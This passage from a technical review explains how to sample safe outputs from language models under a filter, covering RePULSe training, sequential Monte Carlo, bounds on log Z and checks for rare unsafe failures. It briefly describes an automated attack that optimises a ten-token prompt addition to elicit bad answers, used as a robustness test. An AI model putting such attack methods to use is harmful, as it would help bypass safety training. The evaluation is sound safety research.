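where b is positive. It is the usual product with the sign of the reward reversed, so it favours outputs that score badly but that q might still produce. At each step, RePULSe draws samples from the proposal model, corrects them with importance weights, and lowers their probability under q. It also draws samples from q for ordinary reinforcement learning, and updates the proposal model to keep up with q.

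Zhao and colleagues train the proposal model with an objective that penalises it for missing outputs, so that it covers as many kinds of bad output as possible. A few harmless samples do little damage because their importance weights are low.

An early version of RePULSe applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the bad samples, with their own average reward as the baseline. This raised the probability of bad outputs that scored above that average, and the model soon learned to produce them. The later version instead lowers the probability of all the samples, in proportion to their weights.

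The first test used the small model DistilGPT2 with one prompt and two-token answers, so that Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of an answer containing a listed bad word. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

The larger tests used 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial:

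| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, one billion parameters |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad output | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples and RePULSe half as many updates. They compared the rate of bad outputs with the average J. Since J is β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π), the J values of two models differ by β times the difference in their KL divergence from the target π. RePULSe had fewer bad outputs at a given J, most clearly where bad outputs were already rare. At the same divergence from the target, more of its error was therefore towards safer outputs. This distortion is intended, because the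 extra loss pushes the probability of bad outputs below its value under π.

RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated attack better. The attack optimised a ten-token addition to each prompt and succeeded if any of 1,000 answers was bad. This is weak evidence because the test used only ten prompts. In all these larger tests, the reward model used in training also determined which outputs counted as bad, so the results don't show whether RePULSe reduces harm that the reward model fails to detect.

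RePULSe's advantage depends on training close to the optimum. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, it fell far behind standard methods that had twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect it would eventually overtake them, but haven't shown this at scale. They also warn that a capable proposal model would be dangerous if it leaked, since it is trained to produce bad outputs. If the original model almost never produces bad outputs, the proposal model may get too little signal to learn to find them.

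## Measuring how far the samples are from the target

The share of outputs that pass the filter does not measure distortion, as masking in the A/B example shows. The sampler is needed because samples from the target are hard to draw, so comparing its outputs with such samples is usually impractical. The available checks mostly rely on p₀(x)φ(x) being easy to compute for any single text.

### Solving small problems exactly

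If there are few enough outputs to list, a program can compute p₀(x)φ(x) for each, add the results to get Z, and compare the sampler with the exact target. The RePULSe paper did this with two-token answers, and Nie and colleagues did it with short lists of valid JSON outputs.

Enumeration works only for very short texts or short lists, so a sampler can look excellent on every problem small enough to enumerate and still fail on a long answer, where errors accumulate. In the earlier three-letter example, where V̂ is 10% too high after every a, the total variation distance is about 0.06 for texts of ten letters and 0.98 for texts of 10,000.

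### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how even the particles' weights are and takes almost no computation. A low value is good evidence that the proposal differs from the target. A high value is much weaker evidence that the two match, because the formula includes only texts that the proposal drew.

Suppose half of the target's outputs for some prompt are refusals, but the proposal refuses only once in 1,000 draws. Each refusal then has a weight of 500Z, and every other output has a weight of about 0.5Z. With 100 draws, 90% of runs contain no refusals. All the weights in those runs are equal, so the effective sample size is 100, the maximum. In a run that contains one refusal, the effective sample size drops to 1.2, even though that run includes a sample from the half of the target that the other runs miss.

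Resampling also hides problems because it makes all the weights equal again. The effective sample size then returns to its maximum, even if every particle is a copy of the same text.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

Zhao and colleagues, in their 2024 work on sequential Monte Carlo, measure accuracy with a lower and an upper bound on log Z. The idea is easiest to see with one text and no resampling. The importance weight is w = p₀(x)φ(x)/q(x), which equals Z · π(x)/q(x). Taking logarithms and averaging gives

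average of log w over samples from q = log Z − KL(q ‖ π)

average of log w over samples from π = log Z + KL(π ‖ q)

The first average is a lower bound on log Z and requires only samples from q. The second is an upper bound but requires true samples from the target, because samples from q would give the lower bound again. The gap between the two bounds is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

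With N particles, the lower bound is the average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs of SMC. For the upper bound, the algorithm includes one exact target sample among the particles. At every resampling step, it keeps at least one copy of that sample's partial text, and it sets that copy's next token to match the sample. The other particles evolve as usual. Both bounds approach log Z as N grows.

The table shows the bounds for masking in the A/B example, without resampling before the end. The true log Z is −0.68.

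| Particles | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.30 | −0.05 | 2.26 |
| 2 | −1.49 | −0.36 | 1.13 |
| 10 | −0.74 | −0.63 | 0.11 |

With several particles, the gap measures the error in the whole run, including the particles that the sampler discards. It is therefore only an upper limit on the two-way divergence between the returned text and the target. With ten particles, that divergence is about 0.001 nats, roughly a hundredth of the gap. A small gap is good evidence that the outputs are accurate, but they can also be accurate when the gap is large.

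In the refusal example, the lower bound alone would be misleading. Ẑ is half of Z in 90% of runs and barely varies among those runs, so the estimate seems to have converged. The upper bound reveals the problem because half of the planted samples are refusals. With 100 particles, the gap between the bounds is about 1.1 nats. But the upper bound holds only on average over target samples. If refusals made up 1% of the target, 20 planted samples would include none 82% of the time.

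Exact samples can also take a lot of computation to obtain. Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on a small story-writing model, with a target that kept only stories a classifier rated at least 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one. Exact samples are easier to get for some other targets. To test a method that fills in the start of a text given its ending, one can let the base model write 25 tokens and treat the last ten as the required ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the target for that ending. This works because the ending was not chosen in advance. A deployer who wants safe answers to a particular hostile prompt has to fix the requirement in advance, and so generally has to use rejection sampling.

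### Measuring other models with the same bounds

Once log Z is known fairly precisely, it can be used to measure any model whose output probabilities are computable:

KL(q ‖ π) = average over q of log( q(x) / (p₀(x)φ(x)) ) + log Z

Measuring in the opposite direction also requires samples from π. Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on toxic stories, this time using the classifier's probability of toxicity as the factor. PPO is a standard algorithm for RLHF.

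| Method | KL(q ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Distributional policy gradients | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 |

PPO ranks first in the direction it minimises and third in the other, which is more sensitive to missing outputs. Reporting only one direction could therefore favour a method trained to minimise it.

### How many particles seem to be enough

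Many studies have only the lower bound. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the probabilities that two models, or one model with two prompts, give to the same text. Multiplying these probabilities creates the same normalisation problem as multiplying by a safety factor.

They illustrate the distortion with GPT-2 and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying next-token probabilities and rescaling at each step favours generic endings such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole texts favours "Carl Sagan". As a check, they scored 200 completions with a prompt that directly specified a physicist and author. The whole-text scores correlated with this prompt's scores at 0.96, and the step-by-step scores at only 0.09. The direct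 prompt can serve as a rough independent reference, though it isn't the target.

In experiments with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the average of log Ẑ levelled off at around 10 to 25 particles on JSON documents, word sorting and database queries. Chan and colleagues judged this by eye and used ten particles for most of their tests. Ten is a reasonable balance between quality and compute, but the levelling off doesn't show that the samples were close to the target. The average is a lower bound, and it also levels off when extra particles keep missing the same rare outputs, as in the refusal example.

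On JSON documents, a Llama model took 0.33 seconds per output by itself, 4.6 seconds with ten particles and 19.5 seconds with 75. With ten particles, accuracy without resampling was within about a percentage point of accuracy with frequent resampling, so most of the improvement over step-by-step multiplication probably came from the final weights.

### A target that can be sampled

Golowich and colleagues avoid the shortage of target samples by choosing a target that is easy to sample. The base model is a language model with one prompt, and the target is the same model with another prompt. The factor that turns one into the other is

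φ(x) = (probability of x with the target prompt) / (probability of x with the base prompt)

Multiplying this ratio by the base probability gives the target probability, so Z is exactly 1. The same ratio for a partial text is its exact lookahead value V. Because V is exact, the experimenters can add a known error to it and see how the samples change.

The researchers used Qwen3-0.6B, 32 particles and 50 instances in each of two main tests. The first test varied the error in V̂ on texts of 64 tokens. The base and target prompts were identical, such as a request for a scene about a dragon negotiating peace, so an accurate V̂ would have required no steering. The researchers made V̂ favour the same story in another style, such as a news article. This bias was strongest at the start and faded to nothing by the last token. The KL divergence from the target's partial texts to those favoured by V̂,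 measured halfway through, predicted the sampling error well, with a correlation of 0.81.

The second test used the exact V and texts of 32 tokens, and varied how far the target prompt was from the base prompt. The sampling error rose with the KL divergence per token from the target to the base model. Both results agree with the theory of SMC, in which the error depends on the accuracy of V̂ and on how much the target raises the probability of single tokens. In another test, increasing the number of particles from 2 to 128 reduced the error, and SMC did better than best-of-N.

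Golowich and colleagues computed the average log-probability of the token at each position, under both prompts, and added up the differences between the sampler's texts and the target's. This is a fairly weak measure of error, because different distributions can score zero if their averages agree. They chose it partly because 32 particles were too few to closely match the target. The chi-squared divergence in their theorem was too noisy to estimate in these tests and seemed to be far larger than the number of particles, yet SMC still used V̂ effectively.

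This check is easy to repeat with other models and prompt pairs. However, it tests the sampling algorithm with artificial values, so it can't reveal errors in the value model that a real safety system would use. A pair of ordinary prompts is also an easier case than a filter that rejects nearly everything.

### When a worse match gives better answers

On mathematics, by contrast, SMC with 32 particles was at least as accurate as best-of-N on most Math500 problems. The safety factor here is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the target is the base model conditioned on the answer being correct. Golowich and colleagues used a small Qwen2.5 model to write solutions and a seven-billion-parameter model to score partial ones.

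They then took ten of these problems and varied how sharply V̂ distinguished good partial solutions from bad ones. A larger divergence between the target and the distribution implied by V̂ often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what the theory of sampling error would suggest. They attribute this to a sharper V̂ removing more wrong solutions but also some correct ones. Dropping correct solutions greatly increases the divergence but doesn't matter to a user who needs only one correct solution.

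Users don't always want samples close to the target, and closeness helps only if the target is good. Chan and colleagues found that a better approximation usually went with higher accuracy when they multiplied two models' probabilities or took the smaller one, but not when they averaged them. This makes sense, because even exact samples from the average would only match the average of the two models' accuracies.

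The case for fidelity to the target is stronger in safety than in mathematics. Mathematics benchmarks have answer keys, so researchers can check directly whether a distorted sampler does better. Unsafe outputs that a deployed safety filter misses go uncounted, and a distorted sampler may produce far more of them than the target would. Fidelity also matters when the goal is to measure proportions, such as how often a model fails. But a departure from the target can be an improvement if it is known to favour safer outputs, as with refusals on hostile prompts or RePULSe's extra loss.

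### Comparing rewards

Another common check compares the rewards of the sampler's outputs with those of a slower reference method. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a faster form of rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects each step of a diffusion model according to V̂. Ordinary rejection sampling compares V̂ with its highest possible value, so it rejects many steps. The new method learns a lower threshold for each situation and always accepts a step whose V̂ exceeds it. This saves computation but makes the best steps slightly too rare.

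The text diffusion model LLaDA was asked to write a story of three sentences starting with A, B and C respectively. Each correct first letter earned a reward of one third. The table shows the results for β = 0.1, with compute given as a multiple of that needed to generate one ordinary text.

| Method | Average reward | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Best of two | 0.89 | 2.0 |
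| Learned thresholds | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.92 | 12.6 |

The learned thresholds matched the average reward of rejection sampling with about an eighth of the compute. But this reward has only four possible values, so a sampler that stored one story for each value could match the whole reward distribution exactly.

Comparing rewards doesn't check the relative proportions of outputs with the same reward. Under the target, these proportions are the same as in the base model. A sampler therefore matches the target if its rewards have the right distribution and its outputs at each reward level have the same proportions as the base model's. With a hard filter, all acceptable outputs have the same reward, so comparing rewards shows only how many outputs pass.

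The reference method may also be wrong. In a two-dimensional test, Madhow and colleagues rewarded a region that the base model reaches about once in 1,000 samples. Their method closely matched rejection sampling while using 5.5 times the ordinary compute, compared with 69 times for rejection sampling. Both missed the true target because they used the same imperfect V̂. Taking the best of three samples brought the results much closer to the target.

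They also prove a bound on the error that V̂ causes, but the bound includes a factor of e²ᴮ/2, where B is the largest absolute reward divided by β. With rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 240 million. The bound is therefore of little use as a check when guidance is strong.

### Rare failures

If a sampler is within a total variation distance of 0.001 of a target that never produces a forbidden output, the sampler could still produce a thousand forbidden outputs in a million queries. A final check with the hard filter removes only those that the filter recognises. If the target produces one unrecognised unsafe output per million, the sampler could produce 1,001 such outputs per million.

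None of the checks above comes close to ruling this out. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so guaranteeing a distance of 0.001 with this inequality requires a KL divergence of at most 0.000002 nats. The ten-particle gap of 0.11 guarantees only that the distance is at most about 0.17. To be 95% confident from direct testing that failures occur less than once in a million outputs, a tester needs about three million outputs without a failure, and some way to recognise failures that the filter misses.

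A limit on the ratio q(x)/π(x) gives better protection. If no output is more than twice as likely under the sampler as under the target, then a failure that has a one-in-a-million chance under the target has at most a two-in-a-million chance under the sampler. For masking, the ratio is Z/M(x), so a system with an estimate of Z can record the ratio for every output, but the outputs with the largest ratios may never appear in a test. For SMC, Zhao and colleagues note that the probability of a returned text is intractable, because computing it requires summing over all possible sets of particles.

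SMC can still help find failures. If φ is 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for the rest, Z is the failure rate. In the test with extremely toxic stories, plain importance sampling from the base model usually found no such stories. SMC with learned values eventually gave tight bounds on log Z, and guiding the proposal with those values reduced the number of samples needed by orders of magnitude. The estimate covers only failures that the classifier detects.

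### What to report

- The estimated Z for each prompt, with the number of draws behind it. An average over prompts can hide the hostile ones.
- The pass rate before the final filter, and how often the system refuses.
- An estimate of the divergence from the target, with its direction, the length of the texts, and whether it is an upper bound, a lower bound or neither.
- The diversity of the outputs, compared with base-model outputs that pass the same filter.
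- The compute per returned output, including discarded drafts, with any training cost listed separately.
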